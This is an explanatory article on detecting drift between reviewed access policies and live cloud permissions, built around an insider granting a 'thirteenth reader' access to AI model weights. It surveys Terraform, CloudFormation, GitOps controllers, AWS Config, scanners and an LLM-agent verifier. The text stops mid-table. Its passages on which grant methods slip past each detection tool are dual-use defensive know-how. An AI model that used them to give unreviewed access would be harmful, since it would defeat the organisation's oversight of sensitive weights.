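# Detecting drift between reviewed access policy and live cloud permissions

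## What is permission drift?

Permission drift is a difference between the access rules an organisation has approved and those its cloud provider enforces. Organisations that use Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or a similar provider often write down who may read, change or delete each store of data. They keep these rules as files in a code repository, and colleagues check each change before it takes effect. The approved files are the reviewed policy. The provider stores its own set of rules, the live permissions, and applies them to every request. An administrator with enough rights can change the live permissions directly, from a web console or with one command, without changing the files. Access given this way is called an out-of-band grant.

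For much of what a company stores, such a grant is a minor problem that somebody corrects later. It is more serious when reading the data once can do lasting damage, as with model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, and revoking their access later does not remove the copy.

### Origins of the idea

Checking a system against a trusted record is older than the cloud. Tripwire, a free program for Unix computers, appeared in November 1992, after a run of Internet break-ins had left administrators struggling to find every backdoor the intruders had installed. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) explains how the program computes a fingerprint of each file's contents and stores it in a baseline database, along with attributes such as owner and permissions. On later runs, Tripwire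 compares the files with this baseline and reports any additions, deletions or changes. An intruder who can edit the baseline can hide changes, so Kim and Spafford recommended storing it on read-only media. They also designed Tripwire to report changes without modifying the files it checks.

A second line of work began at the University of Oslo. In *Cfengine some facts*, Burgess dates his configuration tool Cfengine to 1993 and says its purpose is to document the desired state of a machine rather than the steps for changing it. According to the version 2 manual from Cfengine (2008), a program on every computer compares that computer with one central description and, if the administrator wishes, corrects any deviation. The program can check file permissions and ownership, among other things.

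Tripwire checks a machine against fingerprints of its earlier state, while Cfengine checks it against a central file that describes how it should be. Cloud drift detection mostly follows the Cfengine pattern, with access rules included in the description.

### How a cloud decides who may read

Every request to a cloud comes from an identity, which Google Cloud calls a principal. A principal may be a person, a group of people or a workload, which is a program such as a training job. Administrators on Google Cloud grant principals roles, which are bundles of permissions, because they cannot grant permissions directly. They record each grant in an allow policy, a document that belongs to one resource and lists which principals hold which roles on that resource.

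The resource may be a single storage bucket, which holds files, or the project, folder or whole organisation that contains the bucket. A role granted at any of these levels applies to everything inside it. Finding out who can read the bucket therefore means checking its own allow policy and those of all its ancestors. Google Cloud calls the union of these policies the "effective allow policy". Two other kinds of rule can take away access that this union grants. Deny policies block particular permissions, and principal access boundary policies restrict which resources a principal is eligible to reach. Google Cloud suggests thinking of the decision as three checks in a row: boundary, then deny, then allow. A request must pass all three to get access.

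AWS divides the rules differently. An identity-based policy belongs to a user or role and lists what that identity may do, while a resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and lists who may use it. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, when the identity and the resource are in the same account, an allow in either policy is enough. An organisation can also set limits across all its accounts. Service control policies cap what the identities in an account may do, and resource control policies cap what anyone may do to an account's resources.

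AWS (2025), in its summary of how the enforcement code reaches a decision, gives the order of evaluation:

1. The starting point is refusal, except for the account's root user, who has full access by default.
2. The code looks through every applicable policy for an explicit deny. One is enough to end the matter.
3. The organisation-wide limits, where they exist, must allow the action.
4. The code then looks for an allow in the resource-based policy or in the identity-based policies, which include the policies of any group the user belongs to.
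5. Permissions boundaries and session policies, which cap a particular identity or a particular login, can narrow the result further.

Leaving the fifth step aside, the rule for most resources within one account comes to this:

*effective access = (identity-based allows ∪ resource-based allows) ∩ organisation-wide limits − explicit denies*

There are exceptions. A boundary that merely omits an action does not stop a resource-based policy from granting that action directly to a named user. By contrast, the policy on an encryption key in AWS's key management service has to allow access explicitly. If a developer encrypts its weights with such a key, a new reader needs permission both to use the key and to read the bucket.

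The provider, then, computes effective access from several documents, which different people may have written at different times. An organisation-wide limit can stop an improper grant from working, but only if it excludes the new reader. When the new reader is an ordinary employee in an ordinary account, the limits may well allow the request.

### Why the files and the live rules can part

Infrastructure as code means describing cloud resources and permissions in files that a tool uses to create them. The most widely used tool is Terraform, which had 62% of the market in 2025, according to a figure cited by Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. They distinguish three representations of the same infrastructure. The first is the files that engineers write. The second is a state file, in which Terraform records the resources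 it manages and the settings it last found on them. The third is the remote state, which is the settings the cloud holds.

An engineer who changes a file runs one command to see which actions would bring the cloud into line with it, and a second to carry them out. Terraform does this by calling the provider's programming interface (API). When a request to read the weights later arrives, the provider evaluates its own stored rules and does not consult the files in the company's repository. The web console, the command line and scripts use the same API as Terraform, and the provider accepts a valid call from any of them. It enforces a rule that one administrator added alone just as it enforces one that colleagues reviewed. The files record the permissions the company intends, and they match the live permissions only as long as everybody makes changes through them.

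Live cloud permissions are also harder to read than the policy files. Yang and colleagues point out that a cloud has no central record of everything in it. A tool has to query each resource for its settings, so it must already know that the resource exists.

For security, the useful definition of drift is any difference between the reviewed policy and the live permissions. AWS (2025), announcing a feature for its infrastructure-as-code service CloudFormation, uses the word more narrowly, for changes somebody makes to code-managed infrastructure through the console, the command line or a software development kit. That definition is natural for a tool vendor, but it covers only resources that the code already describes. It excludes permissions that never appeared in the code, which can expose the weights just as well.

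### Ordinary causes, and the deliberate one

Most explanations of drift begin with people doing their jobs. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and identified three typical situations in which engineers bypass the files:

- During an incident, engineers need a fix at once and use whichever tool is fastest. Drift sets in if nobody copies the emergency change back into the files.
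- When tuning performance, engineers try one setting after another. Writing and deploying code for each trial is far slower than pressing a button in a dashboard.
- While debugging a live system, engineers switch on extra logging, tracing or temporary dashboards, usually straight from the console.

The interviews show that these things happen, but not how often. The examples are not mainly about permissions, although each could involve one. An engineer on call at night, for instance, may need to read a bucket that she normally has no right to read. When AWS introduced drift detection for CloudFormation, it listed updating an access permission as one example of a quick out-of-band fix.

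Some drift happens without anyone deciding to bypass the process. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) notes that bugs in the tools or in the provider's interface can leave a change half done, with permissions in place for only some of the services that should have them. Automatic updates can alter settings later. In *How Drift Detection Helps Maintain a Secure Infrastructure*, the security chief of HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, adds that a change to one resource can alter others that no file describes. HashiCorp sells drift detection and benefits if the problem looks large, but its list of causes agrees with the interviews.

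Drift can also be deliberate. An administrator who wants to give somebody improper access to the weights uses the same console and API call as a colleague fixing an outage, so the live permissions look the same afterwards. A tool that compares them with the policy files can report the difference, but the data it compares doesn't include the reason for the change.

*Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) collected at least seven reports of the program exposing intruders, and dozens from sites that used it to enforce their own administrative rules. Administrators at these sites would find hundreds of altered program files, then learn that a colleague with system-level access had changed them without following the local notification policy. Users chose whether to send in reports, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common malice is. They do suggest that an alert about a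 changed permission will usually turn out to be a colleague's unannounced change, which is why the person who receives it may expect an innocent explanation. A malicious insider can take advantage of that expectation, and can also choose how to make the grant, which an engineer in a hurry has no reason to think about.

### The thirteenth reader

Suppose an AI developer keeps the weights of its most capable model in one storage bucket. The reviewed policy lets two principals read the bucket: a group with twelve members, and the service that trains the model. Colleagues approved the policy, Terraform applied it, and on that day the live permissions matched the policy. Later an administrator, acting alone, lets a thirteenth person read the weights. The administrator could do this in at least four ways.

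Permissions can drift when an administrator edits a permission object that the reviewed policy files describe, so that the live object no longer matches the files. On AWS, this could mean adding another person to a storage bucket's own policy. On Google Cloud, each resource can have only one allow policy, so any grant made on the bucket itself changes that policy.

(b) The administrator creates a new permission object beside the existing one. On AWS, a new identity-based policy can give the thirteenth person access, because within an account it is enough for either that policy or the bucket's policy to allow it. The bucket's policy stays exactly as the reviewers approved it. On Google Cloud, granting a role on the project that contains the bucket has much the same effect, unless the files also cover the project's policy. Terraform does not check for objects it did not create unless someone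 has placed them under its management.

(c) The administrator adds the thirteenth person to the group in the company directory. Members of a group inherit its roles, as Google Cloud explains, so the new member can read the weights without any change to a cloud permission. According to *GCP Users and Group 101* (2020), Google Cloud has no directory of its own, and users and groups belong to the company's Google directory, which has a separate console. Administrators can now manage groups from the cloud console too, but the allow policy still contains only the group's address. The addition counts as drift if the reviewers thought they were approving twelve people, but not if they thought they were approving the group.

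(d) The administrator opens access to a copy of the weights, such as an existing backup or a new copy made in a second bucket. Copying files elsewhere does not copy the bucket's permissions. On Google Cloud, an allow policy covers the resource it belongs to and whatever that resource contains. The thirteenth person never accesses the original bucket, and its permissions and readers remain as approved.

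In all four cases, the same person ends up able to read the same weights, but only (a) changes an object that the reviewed files describe. A tool that correctly compares each described object with its live counterpart could therefore miss the other three.

### What drift detection cannot judge

Comparing the reviewed policy with live permissions also means treating the policy as correct. If reviewers approved twelve people to read the weights when only four need to, and the cloud grants access to those twelve, there is no drift. There is also no drift if the insider adds the thirteenth reader through the normal process and a busy colleague approves the change without reading it closely. Whether a policy was wise has to be judged in the review itself or in a separate audit of who needs access.

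The reviewed policy may also have been wrong from the start. Kim and Spafford found that administrators seldom built their Tripwire baseline from a fresh installation, because that was inconvenient, and instead picked a machine they believed to be clean. At one site that suffered a break-in, the "safe baseline" was the first machine the intruders had attacked. A company that adopts infrastructure as code can repeat the mistake if it generates its first files from whatever permissions are live that day. It can also repeat it later if it uses a tool like Yang and colleagues' to write out-of-band changes back into the files. If the thirteenth reader is already there and nobody questions the entry, it becomes part of the reviewed policy, and removing that person's access directly in the cloud would then register as drift.

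## How do Terraform and GitOps controllers find drift?

Terraform and GitOps controllers each keep a record of the objects they manage, read those objects back from the live system and compare them with the files. Whether they can report the thirteenth reader depends largely on how the engineers wrote the permissions. Either the grant must have changed an object on the tool's record, or the files must also state that no grants may exist beyond the approved ones.

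### Terraform's comparison, step by step

Terraform's preview command, `terraform plan`, makes the comparison. The sequence, as HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* and *terraform plan command* describe it, is this:

1. Terraform evaluates the files to work out which resources they declare, and with what settings.
2. It looks up each declared resource in the state file, which pairs the name used in the files with a real object in the cloud, such as one particular bucket.
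3. It requests the current settings of each recorded object from the provider's API and updates its copy of the state. This step is the refresh.
4. It compares the files with the refreshed state and notes any differences.
5. It proposes the changes that would make the live objects match the files. The cloud stays as it is until somebody runs `terraform apply`.

Suppose the files declare the whole policy of the weights bucket, with one entry for the group of twelve and one for the training service. If an administrator has added a person to the live policy, the refresh returns three entries, and the plan proposes removing the added one.

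The refresh covers only objects recorded in Terraform's state. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, learners cause drift on purpose. Terraform first creates a virtual server, a login key and a security group, which is a set of firewall rules. The learner then uses the AWS command line to create a second security group, open one of its ports to the whole internet, and replace the server's original group with it. The next check reports one changed resource, the server, because its list of security groups now contains a different identifier. The output omits the new group's rules because Terraform has no record of the group and so doesn't retrieve them from AWS. Terraform retrieves them only after the learner adds the group to the configuration files and imports it into the state.

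The security group came to light because a recorded server pointed to it. But if an administrator creates an AWS policy and attaches it to the thirteenth person's user account, which the files may not mention, no recorded object need change. According to HashiCorp's *Continuous validation*, drift detection in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, cannot find resources added entirely outside Terraform, such as new user accounts in the cloud's identity system. It also skips any setting that Terraform does not manage, even on an object that Terraform does manage.

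In refresh-only mode, Terraform can also compare the live settings with the state file alone, which shows what has changed since it last updated its records. If an engineer accepts the result, Terraform writes the live settings into the state file without changing the cloud or the policy files. HashiCorp offers the mode for intentional changes, such as a fix during an incident. But if the change was the addition of a thirteenth reader, the state file now includes that reader. A normal plan would still propose removing the entry, because the policy files lack it. However, according to HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift*, drift detection in the hosted service checks live settings against the state file. On that description, the service would stop reporting the thirteenth reader once somebody had accepted the change, although no reviewer had approved it.

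Teams can run the ordinary comparison from a script with `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode`, which returns 0 if there is nothing to change, 1 for an error and 2 if there are changes to propose. A 2 is weak evidence of an out-of-band grant, since a reviewed change that nobody has applied yet gives the same result. Terraform can also return 0 despite drift if an engineer uses `-refresh=false`, which makes the plan faster but leaves out every external change, or `-target`, which limits the plan to selected resources and their dependencies. HashiCorp advises against routine use of `-target` because it can lead to undetected drift. Engineers can also save a plan and apply exactly those actions later, but the saved plan will not include a grant that an administrator made in between.

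### Authoritative and additive permissions

Even when the bucket is on record, Terraform may compare only part of its policy. It offers three types of permission resource for a Google Cloud bucket. Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, offers the same three, and Pulumi's *BucketIAMMember* (2026) defines them:

- The policy type is authoritative for the whole bucket. It sets the complete allow policy and replaces whatever was there.
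- The binding type is authoritative for one role. It sets the full list of principals who hold that role and leaves other roles alone.
- The member type is additive. It gives one role to one principal and leaves everybody else's access alone.

*IAM policy for projects*, from the documentation of Terraform's Google Cloud plug-in, defines the corresponding types for a whole project in the same terms.

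The choice determines whether Terraform finds the thirteenth reader. Suppose the reviewed files give the group and the training service a reader role on the bucket. The administrator could grant the thirteenth person that role, or a broader one that also allows reading, such as storage administrator. The administrator could instead make the grant on the project that contains the bucket.

| What the files declare | Same role, on the bucket | Broader role, on the bucket | Any reading role, on the project |
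|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bucket policy | Found | Found | Missed |
| Binding for the reader role | Found | Missed | Missed |
| One member entry for each approved reader | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Whole project policy | Missed | Missed | Found |

Member entries miss all three grants because each entry specifies only that one principal holds one role. After the administrator's change, the group and the training service still hold their roles, so every statement in the files remains true. Member entries miss even variant (a), the grant on the bucket itself, which looked easiest to detect, because the files describe two memberships rather than the whole policy.

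Catching variant (b), the grant on the project, requires authoritative control of the project's policy, and the folders and organisation above it need the same treatment. This is riskier than controlling one bucket. An authoritative policy replaces the existing one, so any legitimate grant missing from the files disappears at the next apply, and a project tends to have many more legitimate users than a bucket. Engineers who fear breaking something therefore have good reason to use additive entries for projects, even though an unreviewed grant there would reach more data.

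According to Pulumi, engineers cannot combine the policy type with bindings or member entries on one bucket, because the resources would keep overwriting each other. They can combine bindings and member entries only if the two cover different roles.

On AWS, a bucket can have one bucket policy, which Terraform manages as a single document. If the Terraform files declare that policy, a reader added to the live version shows up as a change. Some teams declare no bucket policy because all their approved grants are in identity-based policies. If an administrator then adds a bucket policy outside Terraform, Terraform has no record of it.

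Identity-based policies, the AWS form of variant (b), are harder to control because one role can have many. Engineers using Terraform's AWS plug-in once listed some of these policies inside the role's declaration, which gave Terraform exclusive control because it could remove any policy missing from the list. The plug-in later moved to a separate declaration for each policy. This matched AWS's interface more closely but allowed other policies on the same role, and many users cited the loss of exclusive control as a reason to keep the old style.

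jar-b (2024), in *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources*, proposed a remedy: another resource type, with a name ending in `_exclusive`, that holds the name of a role and the complete set of policies it may have. An empty set means that the role may have none. In the working version that accompanied the proposal, Terraform detects any additional policy during a plan and removes it during an apply.

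Pulumi documents a released exclusive resource for managed policies, which are separate objects that can be attached to several identities. Users currently have to request a refresh explicitly for it to detect drift reliably. If an engineer later deletes the exclusive resource, the role keeps its policies, but Pulumi stops checking them.

If the administrator attaches a new reading policy to a role that has such a resource, the next plan finds it. But each exclusive resource covers only one identity and one kind of policy. The proposal lists separate resources for roles, users and groups, and for each of these it separates managed policies from inline policies (those written into the identity itself). An account with forty roles would need eighty resources for the roles alone. The administrator can avoid detection by finding an identity without an exclusive resource or creating a new user.

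An older AWS resource controls a policy instead of an identity. According to Pulumi's *aws.iam.PolicyAttachment* (2025), it must list everyone in the account who holds the policy, and it revokes the policy from anyone else. The resource would therefore revoke the reviewed reading policy if the administrator attached it to the thirteenth person, but it would not affect a new policy with the same text and a different name.

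### What CloudFormation compares

AWS's CloudFormation creates resources from template files. Its drift detection compares the settings in the template with the actual ones in AWS and labels each resource as in sync, modified, deleted or not checked. It can also report a value added to a list, such as a new policy on a role.

AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* sets out several limits, and some of them matter for access to the weights:

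- CloudFormation compares only settings that the template or its parameters state explicitly. If the template declares a role without listing its managed policies, a newly attached one falls outside the comparison. Engineers can bring a setting into the check by stating it, even if they only repeat the default.
- Some types of resource do not support drift detection. A stack made up entirely of such resources still gets the status "in sync", although CloudFormation has compared nothing in it.
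- Checking a stack does not check the stacks nested inside it. Somebody has to start a separate check on each of those.
- One resource can attach something to another, as when a policy attaches to a role. CloudFormation takes this into account within a stack but not across stacks, so the results may be wrong if the policy and the role live in different ones.
- CloudFormation never compares the setting that says which encryption key a resource uses, because one key can have several names.

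Drift detection also produces false alarms. CloudFormation reports drift if the template has 1024 MB and the live setting is 1 GB, and it sometimes reports default values that AWS filled in as drift. People who often see such reports may take a real one less seriously.

Before November 2025, CloudFormation's update previews, called change sets, compared the new template only with the last one deployed. If neither template contained the thirteenth reader, the preview gave the engineer no sign that the reader existed. AWS then introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare each resource's settings in the new template, the last deployed template, and the live environment.

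When an engineer executes a drift-aware change set, CloudFormation makes the live settings match the template, even for resources that the new template did not change. CloudFormation can also detect and remove a policy that somebody attached to a role from a different stack, according to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*. This partly fixes the cross-stack weakness in ordinary drift detection.

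Drift-aware change sets fall back on comparing the two templates for 27 resource types that ordinary drift detection supports. These types include the access policies for two specialised kinds of AWS storage, S3 Express and S3 table buckets. If an AI developer kept its weights in an S3 Express bucket, the preview would not show drift in the bucket's policy.

CloudFormation also leaves alone any tags (labels) that the template does not mention. AWS explains that under attribute-based access control, permissions depend on tags, so removing one could break somebody's access. As a result, a tag that an administrator added to grant access without review stays in place too.

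A failed deployment can restore an improper grant. If an update fails partway, CloudFormation returns the resources to their actual state just before the deployment, including any out-of-band changes. AWS presents this as a benefit, and it is one when the out-of-band change was an emergency fix. But if the update had already removed the thirteenth reader before it failed, the rollback would restore that person's access.

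### The GitOps loop

Terraform and CloudFormation check for drift when a person or a scheduled job starts a check, while a GitOps controller runs continuously. Argo CD and Flux, two widely used open-source controllers, work with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of computers. Kubernetes stores its settings as objects, including the rules on who may do what in the cluster. Engineers keep the intended version of these objects in a Git repository, where colleagues review each change, and the controller repeatedly compares the cluster with the repository.

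Argo CD checks the repository for new versions at intervals, and the service hosting the repository can also notify it of a change. It also keeps a watch open on the cluster, so Kubernetes sends it each change to an object as it happens. An edit to a live permission therefore triggers a comparison with the repository's version almost at once, even if nobody has touched the repository.

Two Flux components run on a schedule. One fetches the repository. The other uses a Kubernetes dry run to check whether applying the fetched files would change anything, and applies them if so. It does not watch the objects between runs, so an edit made outside the repository lasts until the next run.

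The two programs also differ in how they respond to a difference. By default, Argo CD only marks the affected "application" (its term for a set of objects from one place in the repository) as out of sync, and a person has to decide what to do. Engineers can switch on automatic synchronisation, but that setting alone only applies new versions from the repository, so an edit to the live cluster still only changes the status. To reverse such edits automatically, they must also switch on self-healing. A further setting, pruning, lets Argo CD delete objects that have been removed from the repository.

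Flux normally restores the repository's version in the same run that finds the difference. But for software packaged with Helm, engineers have to turn drift detection on and can choose to receive only a warning. Automatic restoration removes improper grants sooner, though it can also undo an emergency fix.

### A role binding created outside the repository

In Kubernetes, a role binding gives a role's rights to a list of people or programs. These rights apply to the cluster, not the storage bucket, but they can still give someone access to the weights. Suppose the thirteenth person gains the right to start programs in the namespace (a section of the cluster) where the training service runs. That person can then start a program under the training service's identity, which has permission to read the weights in the bucket.

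If the administrator adds the person to a role binding that is already in the repository, both controllers find the change. They treat the list of names in a binding as a single value, so one extra name makes the live list differ from the reviewed list. Flux removes the name at its next run. Argo CD reports the difference, and also removes the name if the engineers have enabled self-healing.

Variant (b) occurs inside a cluster if the administrator instead creates a new role binding and leaves the old one alone. Argo CD marks the objects it manages, and Flux keeps an inventory of the objects it has applied, so neither tracks the new binding. Argo CD still shows the application as synchronised because every object that came from the repository still matches it. Pruning does not remove the new binding, because it deletes only objects that were once in the repository and have since left it.

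Argo CD can detect this case with orphaned resource monitoring, which is off by default. An administrator turns it on for a project, which is a group of applications. Argo CD then checks the namespaces where those applications run, lists the objects that belong to no application, and puts a warning on the applications concerned. The new role binding would appear in that list, but Argo CD does not delete it automatically, so a person has to notice it and decide what to do.

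Orphaned resource monitoring covers only objects in a namespace. It misses Kubernetes cluster role bindings, which belong to no namespace and give rights across the entire cluster, so an administrator could avoid it by making a broader grant. It also skips namespaces that no application in the project uses. Many Kubernetes add-ons create their own objects, which can fill the list of orphaned resources with harmless entries. Flux has no equivalent standing list. Its command-line tool can trace whether Flux manages a particular object, but someone must already suspect that object.

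### Extending the loop to cloud permissions

By themselves, Argo CD and Flux manage Kubernetes objects, while the cloud provider controls the permissions on the weights bucket. Crossplane, an open-source project, and Config Connector, a Google Cloud product, let engineers describe a cloud resource, such as a bucket or an access grant, as a Kubernetes object that Argo CD or Flux can manage. A controller then calls the provider's API, compares the live resource with the description, and corrects the resource if they differ. Kubernetes cannot notify these controllers of changes made in the cloud, so they have to poll the provider.

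An organisation that adds one of them to Argo CD has two loops in a row. Argo CD compares the repository with the Kubernetes object, and the second controller compares that object with the cloud. An out-of-band grant on the bucket changes neither the repository nor the Kubernetes object, so Argo CD can show everything as synchronised while the thirteenth person has access. Only the second controller can find the grant, so if it has stopped working, neither loop detects the drift.

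The second controller has the same difficulty with additive permissions as Terraform. Google Cloud offers three types in Config Connector:

- `IAMPolicy` is authoritative. Used for the bucket, it removes a reader whom the description does not include.
- `IAMPartialPolicy` merges the described grants with those already on the resource, so an unreviewed grant survives.
- `IAMPolicyMember` manages one principal's grant and leaves the others alone.

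With `IAMPartialPolicy`, deleting an existing grant takes two steps. An engineer first adds the grant to the description and applies the description, which brings the grant under Config Connector's control. The engineer then removes the grant from the description and applies it again. Removing the thirteenth reader this way requires knowing that the reader exists and briefly writing the improper grant into the reviewed files.

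Crossplane's result also depends on what the engineers have described. Many of its cloud provider plug-ins are built from the code of Terraform's plug-ins, so a description that covers one attachment or one member leaves other grants in place. Running the comparison continuously lets Crossplane restore what it manages sooner, but it still does not detect a role granted on an undescribed project.

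### Language-model agents as drift detectors

The tools described so far follow fixed rules, whereas language-model agents choose their own queries and interpret the results. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested whether such agents could check infrastructure reliably when some of their tools return wrong information. For example, if a broken log-reading tool returns nothing, an agent may conclude that the service is healthy.

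The RIVA system divides the work between two agents. A verifier takes a property from the infrastructure files, such as whether one machine can reach another, and decides whether the live system satisfies it. A tool generation agent writes and runs the commands that collect the evidence. The agents share a history of commands and results. The verifier may reach a conclusion about a property only after the history contains a set number of checks, K, each made with a different tool. The reasoning is that two tools with the same goal are unlikely to fail in the same way.

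The researchers compared RIVA with a single agent that used ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Both ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The tasks came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research test environment that creates faults in cloud software and asks agents to detect them, locate them or explain their cause. To simulate unreliable tools, the researchers made the one for logs or the one for performance metrics return empty text without an error. They ran every task five times and allowed up to 45 steps per run. The average success rates were:

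| Agent | All tools correct | Broken log tool | Broken metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring two checks made a large difference. With correct tools, RIVA never took more than 17 steps, while a third of the ReAct runs reached the limit of 45. Requiring three checks made RIVA useless because AIOpsLab rarely offers a third way to test the same property, and the tool generation agent kept looking for one until it ran out of steps.

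The averages are stronger evidence for using a second check than for RIVA's resistance to broken tools. With K at 2, RIVA did better with a broken tool than with all its tools working. Robustness doesn't easily explain that result, which may be partly chance. ReAct also improved on detection tasks, from 50% to 62.5%, when the log tool was broken. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that the agent ignored the long, distracting logs and went straight to the metrics. They also claim that RIVA with broken tools always did at least as well as ReAct with working ones, but in their own results for locating a fault, RIVA scored 20.0% with the broken log tool and ReAct scored 22.2% with working tools.

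None of the experiment's tasks required an agent to find an unreviewed grant of access. They measured how well agents diagnose faults in running software, where logs and metrics can be ambiguous. A bucket's policy entries are much less ambiguous, since a program can request them from the provider and compare them exactly. A success rate near 50% would be poor for this comparison, although a newer model might do better than the one tested. A second check is also less useful if both tools query the same provider API, because an error there would affect both.

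RIVA also begins with the infrastructure files. Its history has one entry for each property it takes from them, and the verifier checks those properties. If the files don't mention the project's permissions, RIVA has no property to check for the thirteenth reader's role on the project, just as Terraform has no object to refresh.

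## What do AWS Config and posture scanners check?

Unlike Terraform, Argo CD and RIVA, which start from files, AWS Config starts from the cloud account. It lists the resources there and records their settings, then records them again when they change. It can therefore record a policy that an administrator created outside the repository and that Terraform would miss. The record alone doesn't show that the policy is improper. Whether the thirteenth reader counts as a problem depends on a rule that somebody has to supply. Posture scanners check live cloud settings against a list of security rules, so their findings also depend on what those rules say.

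### One permission change, step by step

Suppose the administrator writes a new AWS policy that allows reading the weights bucket and attaches it to the thirteenth person's user account. This is the AWS form of variant (b). If AWS Config is recording user accounts, the sequence is as follows, according to AWS:

1. AWS Config detects that the user account has changed. It also re-examines settings periodically, to catch changes that nobody made through the API.
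2. It calls the Describe or List interface for the resource, which returns the current settings. It does the same for related resources. If an engineer removes a rule from a security group, for example, AWS Config looks up both the group and every server that uses it.
3. The configuration recorder stores the result as a configuration item, a record of one resource at one moment. The item includes the resource's settings and its relationships to other resources.
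4. AWS Config publishes a notice of the change through Amazon's notification service, which can pass it to an email address or a program.
5. It evaluates the rules that cover the changed resource. Each rule has a piece of code behind it, which returns one of four results: compliant, non-compliant, not applicable or error.
6. If a resource's compliance has changed, AWS Config publishes another notice, with the old result and the new one.

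The change notices in step 4 cover routine changes as well as improper ones, so few people could read them all in a busy account. The compliance notice in step 6 is easier to act on, but AWS Config sends it only when the result changes. If the bucket has failed a rule for months because of an old exception that nobody cleaned up, adding a thirteenth reader leaves it non-compliant and triggers no new compliance notice.

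Investigators can also use configuration items to look up the policies a user had on any date when the recorder was running. AWS Config links changes to CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, which shows who made the request, when, and from which IP address. A Terraform plan can show that a permission has changed, but not who changed it.

### When a rule runs

A change-triggered rule runs when AWS Config detects a change to a resource within the rule's scope. A periodic rule runs at a frequency the company chooses, such as every 24 hours. Some rules do both.

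A change-triggered rule can miss the thirteenth reader if its scope is too narrow. An engineer who wants to protect the weights might write a rule that covers only storage buckets. Attaching a policy to a user account doesn't change the bucket, so the rule wouldn't run. The engineer would have to add users, groups, roles and managed policies to the scope, or also run the rule periodically.

AWS Config can also evaluate a resource before deployment. A non-compliant result doesn't block the deployment, so this check doesn't stop an out-of-band grant.

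### Recording identities in one region

Since 2015, AWS Config has been able to record users, groups and roles, with their inline policies and attached managed policies, as well as changes to the managed policies a customer writes (AWS, 2015). Customers still have to turn this on because, according to AWS, the recorder by default covers every supported resource type in a region except these identities and customer managed policies.

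The exception exists because a storage bucket belongs to one region, such as Ireland or Zurich, but users, groups, roles and managed policies belong to the whole AWS account. Recording them in every region would produce several identical configuration items for each change. AWS therefore suggests recording them in only one region, and placing the rules that check them in a single region too.

AWS Config cannot record these identity resources in the ten regions where it became available after February 2022, which include Zurich, Spain and Israel. A developer that kept its weights in a Zurich bucket would need one recorder there for the bucket and another in an older region for the identities. A rule about who can read the bucket would have to combine information from both.

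Excluding identities from recording loses more information than excluding most other resources. AWS Config still records the creation and deletion of most excluded resources, but it does this for users, groups, roles and customer managed policies only if the recorder includes them or once did. In an account with the default settings, the new policy on the thirteenth person's user account would leave no configuration item, and a change-triggered rule about users would not run.

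### Seeing many accounts at once

A large organisation usually has many AWS accounts, each with its own recorders and rules. An aggregator copies configuration and compliance data from chosen accounts and regions into one account, where a security team can view it. Accounts in the same AWS organisation don't have to authorise the copying individually.

The aggregator is read-only, so the security team can't use it to install a rule in another account. For that, AWS offers conformance packs, which are bundles of rules that a company can deploy across its whole organisation.

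Coverage across accounts matters most for variant (d), in which the administrator copies the weights. If the copy goes to a bucket in an account without AWS Config set up, the aggregator has no data about that bucket.

### General rules and approved lists

A general rule describes a setting that would be wrong for almost any company. A typical example is *Ensure that S3 buckets are not publicly accessible* in Check Point's CloudGuard scanner, which gives the rule a high risk level. The rule checks a bucket's access control list for AWS's global groups, and its policy for certain allow statements with a wildcard instead of a named principal. One employee's name matches neither, so the rule does not flag the thirteenth reader.

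AWS's *s3-bucket-blacklisted-actions-prohibited* rule goes further by checking the bucket's policy against a list of actions the company supplies, such as deleting files. It fails if the policy lets another AWS account perform any of them. The rule is aimed at other accounts, but an insider would probably give access to a colleague who already has an identity in the developer's own account.

General rules are still useful. A vendor can write them without knowing anything about the customer, and they can catch a public bucket, which would expose the weights to far more people than one improper grant. AWS keeps adding more, and its *Document History* lists four new conformance packs for AI and machine learning in March 2026, including one for systems that customers host themselves. But a pack written for every customer can't include the names of twelve people at one company unless the company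 supplies them.

An approved-list rule starts from those names. The closest ready-made version is AWS's *s3-bucket-policy-grantee-check*. The company lists the permitted identities, and the rule fails if the bucket's policy grants access to anyone else. In AWS's example, the list contains two account numbers, and a policy passes if it admits one or both but fails if it admits a third. If the developer lists the twelve people and the training service, adding a thirteenth person to the bucket's policy makes the bucket non-compliant.

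This rule would catch variant (a), but it checks only the bucket's own policy. It returns "compliant" if the bucket has no policy, so if a developer relies only on identity-based policies, the bucket would pass no matter how many people could read the weights. The rule's parameters specify identities and networks but not actions, so it isn't designed to detect when an approved reader gains permission to change or delete the files.

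AWS's *s3-bucket-policy-not-more-permissive* rule compares a bucket's policy with a complete bucket policy that the customer supplies as the upper limit. This looks even closer to a comparison with the reviewed policy, but the rule compares only permissions given to other accounts, and the supplied policy can be at most 1,024 characters.

### How Cortex defines drift

A scanner can read a company's policy files and still check only general rules. Cortex Cloud, a security product from Palo Alto Networks, connects to a company's code repositories as well as its cloud accounts. It links each block of Terraform or CloudFormation code to the live resource that the block describes, usually by means of a tag. According to Palo Alto Networks' *IaC Drift Detection scans*, it reports drift only when the live resource breaks a security or compliance rule that the code does not break. For any one rule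 there are four possible cases:

| Reviewed code | Live resource | Does Cortex report drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Follows the rule | No |
| Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Yes |
| Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | No |
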